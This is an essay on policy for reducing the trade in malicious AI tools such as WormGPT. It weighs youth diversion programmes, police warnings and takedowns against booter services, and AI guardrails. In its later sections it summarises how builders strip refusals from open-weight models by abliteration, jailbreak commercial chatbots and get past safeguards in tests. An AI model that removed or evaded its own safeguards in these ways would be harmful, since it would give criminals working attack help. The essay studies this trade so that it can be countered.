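In August 2023 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacking incidents, recommended that Congress look into funding programmes to prevent juvenile cybercrime (Axios, *U.S. government board looks to curb teen enthusiasm for cybercrime*, 2023). The recommendation came out of the Board's review of Lapsus$, a mostly teenage group that broke into companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The Board thought that the lighter penalties for juveniles might not deter them, and that few programmes existed to steer them into legitimate security work (Industrial Cyber, *CSRB reports on global extortion-focused Lapsus$ hacker group, provides list of recommendations*).

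The Board was right that the United States had little to offer, but the Lapsus$ case does not reflect well on what other countries had. Britain already had a national prevention programme when Thalha Jubair, one of the two Transport for London hackers, belonged to the group there.

American authorities have tended to begin with an arrest. CyberScoop contrasts the Dutch student who changed his age with a 2019 case in New Jersey, where police arrested four students over a school hack and the school warned of severe consequences. The FBI's work with the makers of Mirai was an exception, but it began only after the bureau had a strong case against them.

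Two of the people Microsoft linked to Storm-2139 were in Illinois and Florida. A US programme like Hack_Right could have considered them if they were young enough and had clean records. It would have plenty of possible partners, since many of the largest security and AI companies are American.

### From a placement to a job

Most participants in these programmes are too young to hire. The Dutch police originally wanted participants in the one-day event to sign up for an IT course, an internship or a job. Andriessen and colleagues replied that this was hard to measure and barely realistic for anyone under 16, and suggested looking for smaller steps, such as entering a legal hacking competition. A company that meets a 14-year-old has to stay interested for at least four years before it can hire him full-time.

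For older participants, trust is the main difficulty. Security testers see their clients' passwords, weaknesses and private data. If a participant with a known hacking offence leaked any of this, the company would have a hard time explaining to the client why he was there. So the company has good reason to keep him away from the work that would interest him most, which may be why Pepijn had nothing to do. A signed agreement solves part of the problem, though a minor may need a parent to sign as well. Companies can also set assignments on systems that contain no client data. For example, a young builder of a malicious AI tool could use the skills he already has to try to make a copy of the company's own chatbot break its rules, and then help fix the problems he found.

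Supervising a participant for twenty hours may take a mentor just as long, plus preparation, because the assignments are tailored to each participant. Companies that help with the Dutch one-day event pay their own costs, and at one event a late cancellation forced the organisers to drop the talk on the games industry. People in the industry were enthusiastic when The Daily Swig asked them about Hack_Right. Mark Nicholls of the security company Redscan wanted to bring in young people who had experimented on the wrong side of the law, partly because skilled staff were scarce. Companies need such recruits less in 2026, as there are fewer vacancies and many experienced people are looking for work.

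Criminal records may be a bigger barrier. If Hack_Right replaces prosecution, the participant may avoid a conviction. If a court adds it to a sentence, he still has a conviction, and an employer who checks may reject him even if his mentor thinks well of him.

Even without a conviction, a participant has to decide what to say about taking part. Pepijn kept quiet about Hack_Right at work because, he said, "I didn't want it to influence where I could get a job." After his conference talk in 2022, some people from DIVD told him they already knew about the school hack. He now thinks they were telling him they were proud of him, but at the time he felt ashamed and still didn't talk about it. A participant who uses a reference from a Hack_Right company also reveals to the next employer why he was there.

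The Dutch organisers of the one-day event partly address this by sending participants home with an online challenge from Cisco, a large maker of network equipment. Participants can list it on a CV once they finish it. The police can see the results, and one developer said that many participants complete it. The certificate is a modest credential, but it shows a skill without revealing anything about the participant's past.

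Some employers will hire people with a criminal past. Marcus Hutchins and Paras Jha both found security jobs, but both were already well known in the industry. The Dutch evaluators studied how the programmes ran and did not set out to follow participants into work, so their studies don't show what share of ordinary participants found security jobs. Police could collect this information cheaply by asking each partner company whether it later employed anyone it had mentored.

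Young people who never offended give some idea of what a company or mentor might encourage. *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?* reports interviews with 15 people who began hacking legally before they were 18. Like the criminal hackers, they had become interested in computers early, but they also wanted to make systems more secure and felt a moral duty to report flaws. People who already felt this way may have been less likely to offend. It is also unclear how a placement would teach this duty to a builder who tells himself that his customers are responsible for what they do with his chatbot. Spending an afternoon with a company that had lost its files to ransomware might teach him more.

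Adults over 25 have the fewest options. Hack_Right takes participants up to age 23, the one-day event takes them up to 25, and re_B00TCMP is for school students. A 35-year-old developer who lost his job and started selling a malicious AI tool is too old for all three. He needs an employer who will hire him despite what he has done in the past year, and these programmes were not set up to find him one.

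## Warnings, arrests and takedowns

Police can also buy advertisements, arrest sellers and seize websites to reach people who would never join a diversion programme, including developers too old for one and people who, like Owen Flowers, turn the offer down. Researchers have measured what these tactics do to booters, or attack-for-hire services, but no comparable measurements exist for malicious AI tools.

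### The closest market that researchers have studied

Booters typically charge $10 to $20 a month. As with crime chatbots sold by subscription, the operator maintains the service and advertises it to strangers, and the customer needs almost no skill.

Researchers can estimate the number of booter attacks, but no outsider can count how often people ask a crime chatbot for malware. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers, which send a much larger reply to the victim. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs honeypots, computers set up to look like these servers. When a booter tries to use one, the honeypot records the victim's address, so researchers can estimate how the number of attacks changes each week and which countries the victims are in.

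### Search advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning young people that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The advertisements appeared when somebody in the UK searched for booters. Many customers thought that booters were legal or that the police didn't care, and the advertisements corrected this while they were looking for one.

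*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared attacks on British and American targets. Attacks on both grew during 2017, with slopes of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States on a common scale. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. British attacks stayed level until August 2018, then started growing again. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and seems to have stopped growth for seven or eight months. Because attacks stopped growing but did not fall, the researchers think the advertisements kept new customers out and had little effect on existing ones.

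The comparison covers two countries during a busy period for the police. A British court sentenced a teenager over a booter called vDOS just before the campaign began. The National Crime Agency was also visiting booter customers at home in those years.

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested the idea on seven later campaigns in six European countries, using data from the same honeypots. They measured how much attacks changed in each country when its campaign began, and subtracted the change over the same weeks in similar countries that had no campaign. By this measure, attacks fell by 36.1 per cent in Portugal and rose by 29.6 per cent during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five campaigns had no statistically significant effect.

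These results are about what we would expect if the advertisements did very little and attack numbers varied for other reasons. But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The comparison for the first Dutch campaign included only five countries, and by our calculation from the published figures, attacks would have had to fall by about 28 per cent for the result to be statistically significant. Records from one booter suggest that only 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from customers in the Netherlands, the only people who could see the advertisements. To reach that threshold, the campaign would therefore have had to prevent well over half of those customers' attacks.

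Moneva and Leukfeldt suspect that the home visits, alone or combined with the advertisements, explain the better British result. This seems plausible, because a warning is more convincing to someone who knows a person the police have visited. The evidence for advertising alone is weak, though it is cheap enough that even a small effect could justify it.

### What people click on

In early 2021 the Dutch police tested four messages in Google search advertisements. *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) describes how Google rotated them for 14 weeks among people whose searches matched any of 123 phrases, such as "free stresser". Google showed the advertisements 71,475 times, and people clicked on them 4,457 times. The researchers compared the messages when they appeared at the top of the results.

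| Type of message | Headline, in English | Share of views that led to a click |
|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | 7.6% |
| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 5.4% |

The message closest to diversion did worst, but it offered training for e-sports competitions as the legal alternative, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a security job offer. The social message drew more clicks than the legal threat, which fits the importance of friends in hacking.

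About 85 per cent of visitors left the linked page at once, whether it carried the police's name or that of an e-sports league. The rest stayed for about 17 seconds on average. The police paid roughly €2 a click, or about €13 for each person who stayed. The experiment measured clicks rather than offending. Some people may have clicked only out of curiosity, since the largest spike in interest came on the day of a big attack in the Netherlands.

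Police could buy similar advertisements for searches such as "WormGPT", but these would mostly reach buyers of malicious tools. Someone who wants to build one searches for how to run an open-weight model or remove its refusals. Thousands of hobbyists run the same searches, and a warning about prison would confuse most of them.

### Taking booters offline

Collier and colleagues also estimated the effects of arrests, court cases and closures on the number of attacks worldwide between June 2016 and April 2019. They modelled weekly attacks like this:

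ln(*A*) = *a* + *bt* + *s* + *cD*

*A* is the expected number of attacks in a week, *t* is the week number, and *s* adjusts for the time of year, since attacks vary with school holidays. *D* is 1 in the weeks after an intervention and 0 otherwise. The growth rate *b* was 0.010, or about 1 per cent a week. For the FBI's December 2018 operation, *c* was −0.393. Since *e*^(−0.393) = 0.675, attacks were about 32 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

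*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of model to the larger takedowns of 2022 and 2023. The first five rows of the table come from Collier and colleagues and the last two from Vu and colleagues.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hackforums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
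| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Second Mirai sentencing and other police action, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police in several countries seize 48 booters, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear change | – |

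The first five figures probably make enforcement look somewhat more effective than it was. Collier and colleagues identified periods when attacks fell below the expected level, then matched those periods to events in the news. There were about a dozen such events in under three years, so even a random dip would have had a fair chance of falling near one.

One of the longest-lasting effects came from closing the Hackforums section where booters advertised, which the forum's owner did after a phone call with an FBI agent. Customers lost the place where they compared services, and a replacement forum attracted only about 800 members. Police can't expect every forum owner to cooperate, but a forum's ban on advertisements for malicious AI tools might damage the trade more than the arrest of one seller.

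Of the 48 booters seized in the December 2022 operation, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same name. The other 23 never returned. Police arrested seven people at the same time, which may explain some of those closures. The booters that came back got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. But the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks, partly because new, smaller booters opened. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported, survived both operations.

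In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The least committed operators had probably left after the first operation, and those who remained had learned to prepare. Even the fall in attacks in December 2022 may be partly seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas.

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which showed a warning to anyone who registered. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and visits dropped off about a week after the busiest day. The agency hoped that customers would start to wonder whether the police ran the next booter too, and forum users did discuss this. Vu and colleagues found that users in 2018 joked about how little the police could do. By 2023 more of them were afraid of arrest, and hardly anyone still argued that booters were legal.

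*Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, argues that turning booters from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would be a success. That is a reasonable aim for malicious AI tools too, though committed criminals do most of the serious harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People mostly buy booter attacks to knock other players off a game or disrupt a school exam, and many are teenagers who can be put off by learning that it's a crime. Some buyers of crime chatbots are also curious beginners, but others want to commit fraud and already know that it's illegal.

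A booter also needs equipment that can generate attacks, such as a botnet or servers that hide where traffic comes from. A few suppliers control much of this equipment. Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers handled 97 per cent of the automated requests sent to seized booters. Many of those requests probably came from smaller booters reselling attacks. When police took down Webstresser, several smaller booters disappeared with it. By contrast, a crime chatbot running on an open-weight model needs one rented computer, and the builder can move to another in an afternoon.

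A company can disrupt chatbots that pass requests to its commercial model. OpenAI stopped three of the nine crime chatbots that Lin and colleagues had obtained just by retiring old models. Companies that look for the accounts behind these chatbots could presumably do more, at least until the builders switch to open-weight models.

Malicious AI tools are also easier to copy than booters. Booter source code has leaked many times, but anyone who copies it still needs the means to attack. A builder who publishes an altered model has given away nearly the whole product. If a crime chatbot closes, its customers can try an ordinary one, but a closed booter's customers have no lawful substitute. According to Hughes and colleagues, criminals who use AI mostly use ordinary chatbots already.

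A takedown would probably reduce the supply of crime chatbots for even less time than it reduces booter attacks. The damage to buyers' trust may carry over better from booters to chatbots. Buyers already have good reason to fear fraud, and a few fake services run by the police would give them another reason to distrust sellers.

### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs on Security published an interview with its developer. *WormGPT* (2026), a blog post by the security company SOCRadar, reproduces a forum advertisement from the next day that offers a program called Evil-GPT for ten dollars as the best alternative. WormGPT had cost at least €60 a month.

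The advertisement doesn't show that Evil-GPT worked or that anyone bought it. The seller couldn't have built and tested a serious product overnight, so he had either made it already or put it together hastily. He must have thought that WormGPT's closure had left customers looking for something else. Other supposed rivals were on sale that year, but some, like FraudGPT, had appeared around the same time as WormGPT, so not all of them were replacements. Many were jailbroken versions of ChatGPT, and forum users complained that the sellers only wanted their money.

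Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended, and in 2024 they were advertising a "WormGPT 3.0". The security company Cato Networks examined two tools posted under the name in October 2024 and February 2025, and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on Grok. SOCRadar bought access to another from an ordinary public website and received it within about an hour through the messaging app Telegram. The tool wrote a keystroke recorder similar to ones anyone can find online, and ransomware that hardly worked.

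Over a hundred news outlets covered WormGPT. The coverage frightened its developer into closing it but also made the name famous, and later sellers got free publicity from this without needing him. Journalists and security companies could reduce this effect by describing how such a tool works and what it fails to do without repeating its name in every headline.

Exposure removed one experienced seller from the market. Interest in crime chatbots later fell too, probably more because customers were disappointed than because one developer had left. Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139 unsettled the network's suspected members, though it's unclear whether any stopped for good.

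Customers also face risks. In February 2026 someone posted what they said was the user database of a website trading as WormGPT, with email addresses and payment details for over 19,000 people. If it's genuine, police now have the kind of customer list they have used before to arrange home visits.

### The TeamPCP arrests

On 26 August 2026 police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they suspect of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them. TeamPCP hides malicious code in open-source software so that it spreads to everyone who installs the software. The group attacked LiteLLM, a program many companies use to connect to language models, but it is not known for selling malicious AI tools.

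According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), TeamPCP was a loose community of skilled people with no single boss. The 21-year-old suspect, whom the site calls Ellis, said he had stopped committing crimes for the group in March and that at least one other person had taken over. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if it's true, TeamPCP carried on without him, since the group claimed in May to have broken into at least 3,800 GitHub code repositories.

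TeamPCP had also made itself easier to replace. In May the source code of its self-spreading program appeared online, and the group offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the biggest attack with it. Security researchers saw the contest as a way to recruit. As with Mirai, anyone who had downloaded the code could keep using it whatever happened to its authors.

KrebsOnSecurity published its account the day after the arrests, too soon to show whether attacks fell. If they did fall in the following weeks, the arrests would not be the only explanation, because GitHub and other platforms had begun delaying automatic updates to give people time to catch poisoned versions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare attacks on platforms that had added the delay with attacks on those that hadn't.

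### Punishment, warnings and reputation

Collier and colleagues list six sentencings of people linked to booters and Mirai during the period they modelled, but their final model includes a fall in attacks after only two of them. They conclude that publicised sentences have no consistent effect. They also cite Ladegaard, who found that heavily reported sentences seemed to increase the revenue of online drug markets. News of a trial may advertise a market to people who didn't know it existed, much as press coverage did for WormGPT.

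Police action can also provoke people. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose to about two and a half times the expected number for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think this was revenge.

The evidence that an arrest makes a young hacker more admired is indirect, though some people worry about this and it could easily happen in a group that values daring. Ladegaard measured the sales of a whole market rather than the reputation of the person on trial, and the closure of WormGPT made its brand famous, not its developer's forum name. Researchers could test the idea more directly by comparing forum members' reputation scores and private messages before and after news of their arrest, though many of those accounts would go silent.

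Warnings have a mixed record too. In several experiments, researchers set up computers for hackers to break into and put warning banners on them. The banners did not reduce the number of break-ins. Some studies found that the banners shortened break-ins, but critics point out that many of the "hackers" were automated programs, which don't read warnings. In another experiment, some warnings halved visits to a pornography site of doubtful legality. Casual visitors to such a site are probably more like a teenager looking for his first booter than an established seller.

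For a young person who has done little wrong so far, a warning is usually the better first response. It costs little and spares them a criminal record, and diversion has modestly reduced reoffending in ordinary youth crime. But some people ignore warnings, as Flowers did, and when somebody keeps breaking into hospitals' computers, arrest is the only way to protect the victims.

Warnings also depend on punishment. If the police never arrested anyone, forum users would soon notice and stop taking cease-and-desist notices seriously. The growing fear of arrest that Vu and colleagues found followed years of both warnings and arrests. This is a reason to arrest enough sellers to make warnings credible, but not to lengthen sentences. Courts can also confiscate profits, which hurts sellers motivated by money without making them look like heroes. A British court ordered the teenager behind a booter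 called Titaniumstresser to repay £69,629 or spend two more years in prison.

### From a police operation to an offer of help

An operation against one service can give the police hundreds or thousands of people to contact. In 2015, after the customer database of a booter called LizardStresser leaked, British police arrested six people and visited about 50 others at home. In April 2026, officials seized 53 booter domains and European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop, according to headlines collected by Aviatrix, a cloud security company. Such an email could link to a legal hacking competition or a course, though it can't replace a visit, where an officer can work out what the person needs.

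Police have mostly aimed such messages at customers, though takedowns also make some sellers think about leaving. Two of the 23 booter operators who never returned after December 2022 said openly that they were giving up, and tried to sell their sites and source code or find freelance work. One message from May 2023 lists half a dozen programming languages and offers small projects very cheaply. Its author had skills and wanted legal work, but as far as anyone knows, the police who closed his business did not introduce him to an employer. If he sold the code, somebody else may have reopened the booter.

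The best time to make sellers an offer is probably the first few weeks after a takedown, before those who are wavering have found a new server. In their conference slides, Collier and colleagues suggest concentrating on the people who manage booters' servers, who have middling technical skills and do tedious work that earns them little respect. The same is probably true of whoever keeps a crime chatbot running. Police already know where to find such people. Dutch officers posted in booters' Telegram channels after the takedowns, and the National Crime Agency replies to people who ask for criminal tools on Hackforums.

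Ellis's arrest came late. He told KrebsOnSecurity that he had been homeless before joining TeamPCP, had struggled with drug addiction, and had earned about $20,000 from the group. He also said employers won't listen to anyone without qualifications. In June 2025, at about the time he says he went back to selling stolen access, somebody opened an account in his real name on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. So he had probably found a legal route on his own and earned too little from it, or never really tried it. About two weeks before his arrest, he told KrebsOnSecurity that he was ready to leave crime and turn himself in once he had tied up some loose ends. Less than a day later, he posted a photograph of what looked like drugs.

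He may not have meant it, but somebody who says this to a journalist might also say it to an adviser who could arrange a lawyer, drug treatment and a meeting with prosecutors. He would need all three before a security placement could help him.

Fake booter sites run by the police make job offers harder to believe, because a seller who has read about them will probably suspect another trap. A charity or a former hacker whom forum members recognise might be more likely to get a reply, provided the police promise not to use the conversation as evidence and keep that promise.

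## Whether fewer builders would mean fewer malicious AI tools

Whether diversion would leave fewer malicious AI tools on sale depends largely on replacement. The number of builders that a programme removes is roughly

builders removed = people reached × share who would have built × programme's effect × (1 − replacement)

The share who would have built malicious AI tools includes both newcomers who would have started and sellers who would have continued. The programme's effect is the fraction of these people it stops. Replacement is the fraction of those stopped whose places are taken by other builders.

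Here are two illustrations with invented numbers.

| | 1,000 teenagers at risk | 50 active sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would have built | 1% | 50% |
| Programme's effect | 30% | 20% |
| Replacement | 50% | 50% |
| Builders removed | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Ten of the 1,000 teenagers would have become builders. The programme stops three of them, but others replace half of those three, leaving 1.5 fewer builders. Of the 50 sellers, 25 would have carried on. The programme stops five of them, and others again replace half, leaving 2.5 fewer. The programme for sellers removes one builder for every 20 people it reaches, compared with one for every 667 teenagers, so it could cost 33 times as much per person and still be as good value. It also works immediately, whereas a 14-year-old might not have built anything for years. But a programme for teenagers may prevent many other offences that this calculation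 leaves out.

Because the formula only multiplies, halving any of the first three inputs halves the result, so the most important unknown is the one we could be most wrong about. Each row of the next table changes one input from a low guess to a high one and keeps the others fixed. The ranges are guesses too.

| Input | Range for teenagers | Builders removed | Range for sellers | Builders removed |
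|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would have built | 0.1% to 3% | 0.15 to 4.5 | 25% to 75% | 1.25 to 3.75 |
| Programme's effect | 10% to 50% | 0.5 to 2.5 | 5% to 40% | 0.6 to 5 |
| Replacement | 95% to 10% | 0.15 to 2.7 | 95% to 10% | 0.25 to 4.5 |

The biggest unknown is how many teenagers would ever have built a malicious tool. Even an estimate of 1 per cent may be far too high. On Hackforums, about one active account in 2,300 belonged to a known key actor. If the same share applied to teenagers, the programme would have to reach about 15,000 of them to remove one builder.

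For sellers, the biggest unknown is the replacement rate. The higher it already is, the larger the share of the programme's benefit that a further rise removes. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent removes a tenth of the benefit, while a rise from 90 to 95 per cent removes half.

Finding 50 sellers would also be difficult. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) used a security company's collection of posts from 170 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. It identified 27 malicious AI products in conversations from the first seven months of 2025, and forum members mentioned 21 of those only once or twice. A programme for 50 sellers might have to enrol almost everyone who sells these tools.

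### What replacement depends on

When a seller leaves, the remaining sellers can charge a little more or pick up his customers. This attracts new sellers, while some customers give up. In the simplest economic model,

replacement = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

Here, when prices rise by 1 per cent, the number of sellers grows by *a* per cent and *d* per cent of customers leave. New sellers replace three-quarters of those who go if *a* is 3 and *d* is 1, but only a quarter if *a* is 1 and *d* is 3.

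The model treats all tools as alike and assumes that sellers want money, so it is of little use for understanding volunteers who give a tool away for status. It does show that replacement depends on how easily others can start and what else customers can use. Customers of a crime chatbot can try jailbreaking an ordinary one, which makes *d* large and replacement low. But those who do still get help from AI, so a programme could reduce the number of malicious AI tools without much reducing the use of AI in crime.

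### Reasons to expect quick replacement

Fewer builders might not mean fewer malicious AI tools, mainly because the underlying models are free. Removing a model's refusals used to take retraining, which needs suitable data and computing power. Lin and colleagues describe a less demanding method called abliteration, which finds the pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and removes it, so the model can no longer refuse. They also found scripts on hosting platforms that automate building uncensored models.

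These models are also hard to withdraw. Of the 11,598 uncensored models that the researchers identified on Hugging Face, 3,826 had also appeared on at least one of five other platforms. Even if Hugging Face deleted them all, a builder could still download a third elsewhere, as well as any that people had saved.

Builders who can't do the work themselves can hire someone. In the conversations that Dupont and colleagues studied, a customer offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model for illegal questions, and two people said they could do it. Other developers offered to build custom systems or to host large models for buyers who lacked the hardware. If a programme diverts a front man's only coder, he may be able to hire another on the forum where he advertises.

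New malicious AI services were still appearing three years after WormGPT closed. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reported in August that the security company Trellix had found MessiahGPT, an uncensored service marketed to criminals. A month later, Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, described Luciferus, a subscription service that the security company Sophos had found and judged capable of generating malware. Neither discovery shows how many customers these services have.

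Security companies and academics disagree about whether the trade in malicious AI tools is growing. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported in June that AI-powered crime tools were surging on the dark web, based on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of purpose-built criminal models had been falling since early 2024. Both could be right if sellers are adding AI to ordinary phishing kits and malware while interest in crime chatbots fades. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that Sophos found both new and established sellers offering such kits. But Halcyon, Sophos and Trellix all sell security products, and an advertisement is poor evidence that a product exists, so the academic account deserves more weight on whether anyone uses these tools.

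### Reasons to think that skilled builders are scarce

Many people can put up a website for a chatbot, but far fewer seem able to make one that criminals find worth paying for. Dupont and colleagues concluded that expertise in malicious AI was limited to a small core of innovators who had not reached a critical mass. They judged only 163 of the 12,707 discussions their search returned relevant enough to keep.

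They also rated the technical level of the 163 conversations. About 40 per cent were at a low level, 28 per cent at a medium level and 32 per cent at a high level, where participants seemed able to design and run their own systems. That high-level share is larger than one would expect if only a tiny core of people had such skills. But the researchers rated conversations rather than people, and one expert can raise the level of a thread full of beginners. Many of the conversations also came from XSS and Exploit, where skilled people gather. Some contributors may have been security analysts posing as criminals.

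Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a small core among fraudsters too. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor network, and sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, from hacking tools to money laundering. The 8.8 per cent of the 50,761 accounts that were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4 per cent of the content. The 89 accounts that took part in all three of the later stages and at least one earlier stage wrote 6.8 per cent of the content.

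The researchers argue that police should concentrate on these connecting members. This is reasonable if the aim is to disrupt the forum, but people who post a lot do not necessarily have rare skills, and the researchers did not identify any of these accounts as builders of malicious AI tools. A diversion programme that chose people by how often they post might recruit mostly people who lack the skills to build such tools.

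Dupont and colleagues similarly recommend finding the innovators on forums and mapping their contacts so that police can focus limited resources on the most important people. They also suggest flooding markets with fake products to destroy buyers' trust. Distrust might make sellers who leave harder to replace, since newcomers without a reputation would find it harder to win over the old customers. But it could also protect established sellers from competition.

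Both sides have good evidence because they describe different builders. Someone who resells access to a jailbroken commercial model is easy to replace, so diverting them probably changes the number of tools very little. A builder with a working product and customers who trust them is much harder to replace. If 90 per cent of diverted resellers were replaced, but only 30 per cent of diverted skilled builders, diverting one skilled builder would reduce the number of builders as much as diverting seven resellers. However, most of the people a programme could find would be resellers.

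### AI coding tools and the skill barrier

If AI coding tools let any beginner do a skilled builder's work, skilled builders would no longer be scarce. Forum posts up to July 2026 suggest this had not happened. Claude was a standard coding tool on the forums by then, but Hughes and colleagues found that beginners still got little from it. Complaints about technical debt, the problems that build up when people add to code they do not understand, had become much more common since January.

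As some evidence on the other side, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a researcher with no hacking experience who solved four of five security competition exercises with the help of an AI agent. The unsolved exercise also had the lowest success rate among the human competitors. But this was only one person, and competition exercises have known solutions. The researcher also had a background in systems engineering, so the result fits the view that the tools help people who already have related skills. It still suggests that an ordinary engineer can now learn hacking quickly, which matters if layoffs are pushing engineers towards the forums.

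If AI tools mostly help skilled people, diverting one of them removes more criminal work than it would have in 2022. But those who remain can also do more. A programmer who could once run two services may now be able to run five, and could take over a departed competitor's customers without hiring anyone, leaving fewer builders but the same number of tools. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether sellers are short of programming time or of customers. Most sellers of crime chatbots seem short of customers, so a skilled competitor would have time to take on more.

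Palmer describes forum members who fear that people selling AI tools will take work from those who write malicious code by hand, and one who also expected the products to get worse. A malware writer who is losing customers might be unusually willing to consider a legal job, although legal programmers also worry about losing work to AI.

The spread of ordinary coding assistants also makes purpose-built criminal models less important. On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues counted 968 mentions of general-purpose models and 109 of criminal ones such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. AI of any kind came up in only 0.3 per cent of posts and comments, and 62 per cent of those were in the hacking community. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports threat intelligence suggesting that criminals mainly trade prompts, tools and access and put less effort into developing AI themselves.

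A programme could therefore persuade every builder of malicious AI tools to stop without changing most criminal use of AI. Someone who uses a coding assistant to maintain a botnet, for example, has not made or sold a malicious AI tool. This is a good reason to offer help to skilled people on criminal forums whatever they make, and to treat any change in the number of crime chatbots as only a small part of the programme's results.

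### What stronger models could change

The forum evidence ends in July 2026, before several much stronger models became available. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into its hardest range without human help in every completed run. The range had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a forum user with an ordinary account could not expect the same help.

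Open-weight models matter more for builders because nobody can ensure that the models' safeguards stay on. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched on three new ranges a model that Anthropic released in June. Moonshot published the weights in November. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on such tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. If the gap stays the same, by the middle of 2027 somebody could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

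A model that plans and carries out an attack by itself could make skill less scarce, because a beginner who doesn't know what to ask a coding assistant may get much further with it. If the model were open-weight, it would also remove the common objection that such models are too weak. In June 2025, a member of XSS told others not to bother running models at home because they would never get even 1 per cent of the power of a commercial one. That advice is already out of date for people who can afford the hardware.

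The effect on the number of malicious AI tools could go either way. If anyone can download a strong model and remove its refusals, there is less reason to pay a builder. But the strongest models need expensive machines that most forum users don't own, so a builder could rent the machines and sell monthly access. Crime chatbots failed in 2023 and 2024 largely because they didn't do what their advertisements promised. A service that did would attract repeat customers, and its builders would earn more and be harder to tempt away. A programme that looks too expensive for the builders of 2025 might then be worth the money.

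### Guardrails as the main alternative

Diversion is meant to reduce the number of people who want to build malicious AI tools, while guardrails make the tools harder to build. Guardrails apply to every user of a commercial model, so a company doesn't have to find the builders.

Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical about AI, found compelling evidence that guardrails make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners, even though determined people get around them. They argue that it is hard to build a lasting business on a jailbreak that fails after a week. By spring 2026, jailbreaks had become more elaborate. One forum method needed several programs and models from two companies.

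The imaginary 16-year-old earns €400 a month, or €4,800 a year, from a malware-writing chatbot. If he runs it on a commercial model and spends five hours a week finding a new jailbreak, he makes about €18 an hour, not counting time spent answering complaints. Better guardrails might raise the search to ten hours a week and cut his pay to about €9 an hour, which is less than many legal jobs pay. Guardrails can therefore make diversion easier by reducing the income that a legal job has to match.

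Stronger safeguards may also make builders harder to replace. Fewer people can take over a departed seller's customers if jailbreaking a commercial model takes persistence and skill than if anyone can do it in a minute.

Guardrails also create demand for malicious AI tools. A company that tightens its guardrails may see less crime on its own service and more advertisements for illicit alternatives. This would still be good if the alternatives are worse or more expensive.

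Criminals also worry that AI companies are watching them. Dupont and colleagues found broad agreement among experienced forum users that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and one user advised others to treat every chat as an interview with an investigator. This belief alone could give companies some of the benefit of monitoring. But it also gives careful criminals a reason to move to open-weight models, which they can run without being monitored.

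The strongest models' guardrails vary greatly in effectiveness. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the techniques, so the comparison may favour Claude. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every time, a builder with a copy of the model could have removed the refusals.

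Hosting platforms have some influence over builders who run their own models. Lin and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face look for uncensored models itself instead of waiting for users to report them, and that companies renting out computing power check what customers train models on. These measures would make building harder for beginners but would also affect the many hobbyists who use uncensored models lawfully.

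### Comparing the interventions

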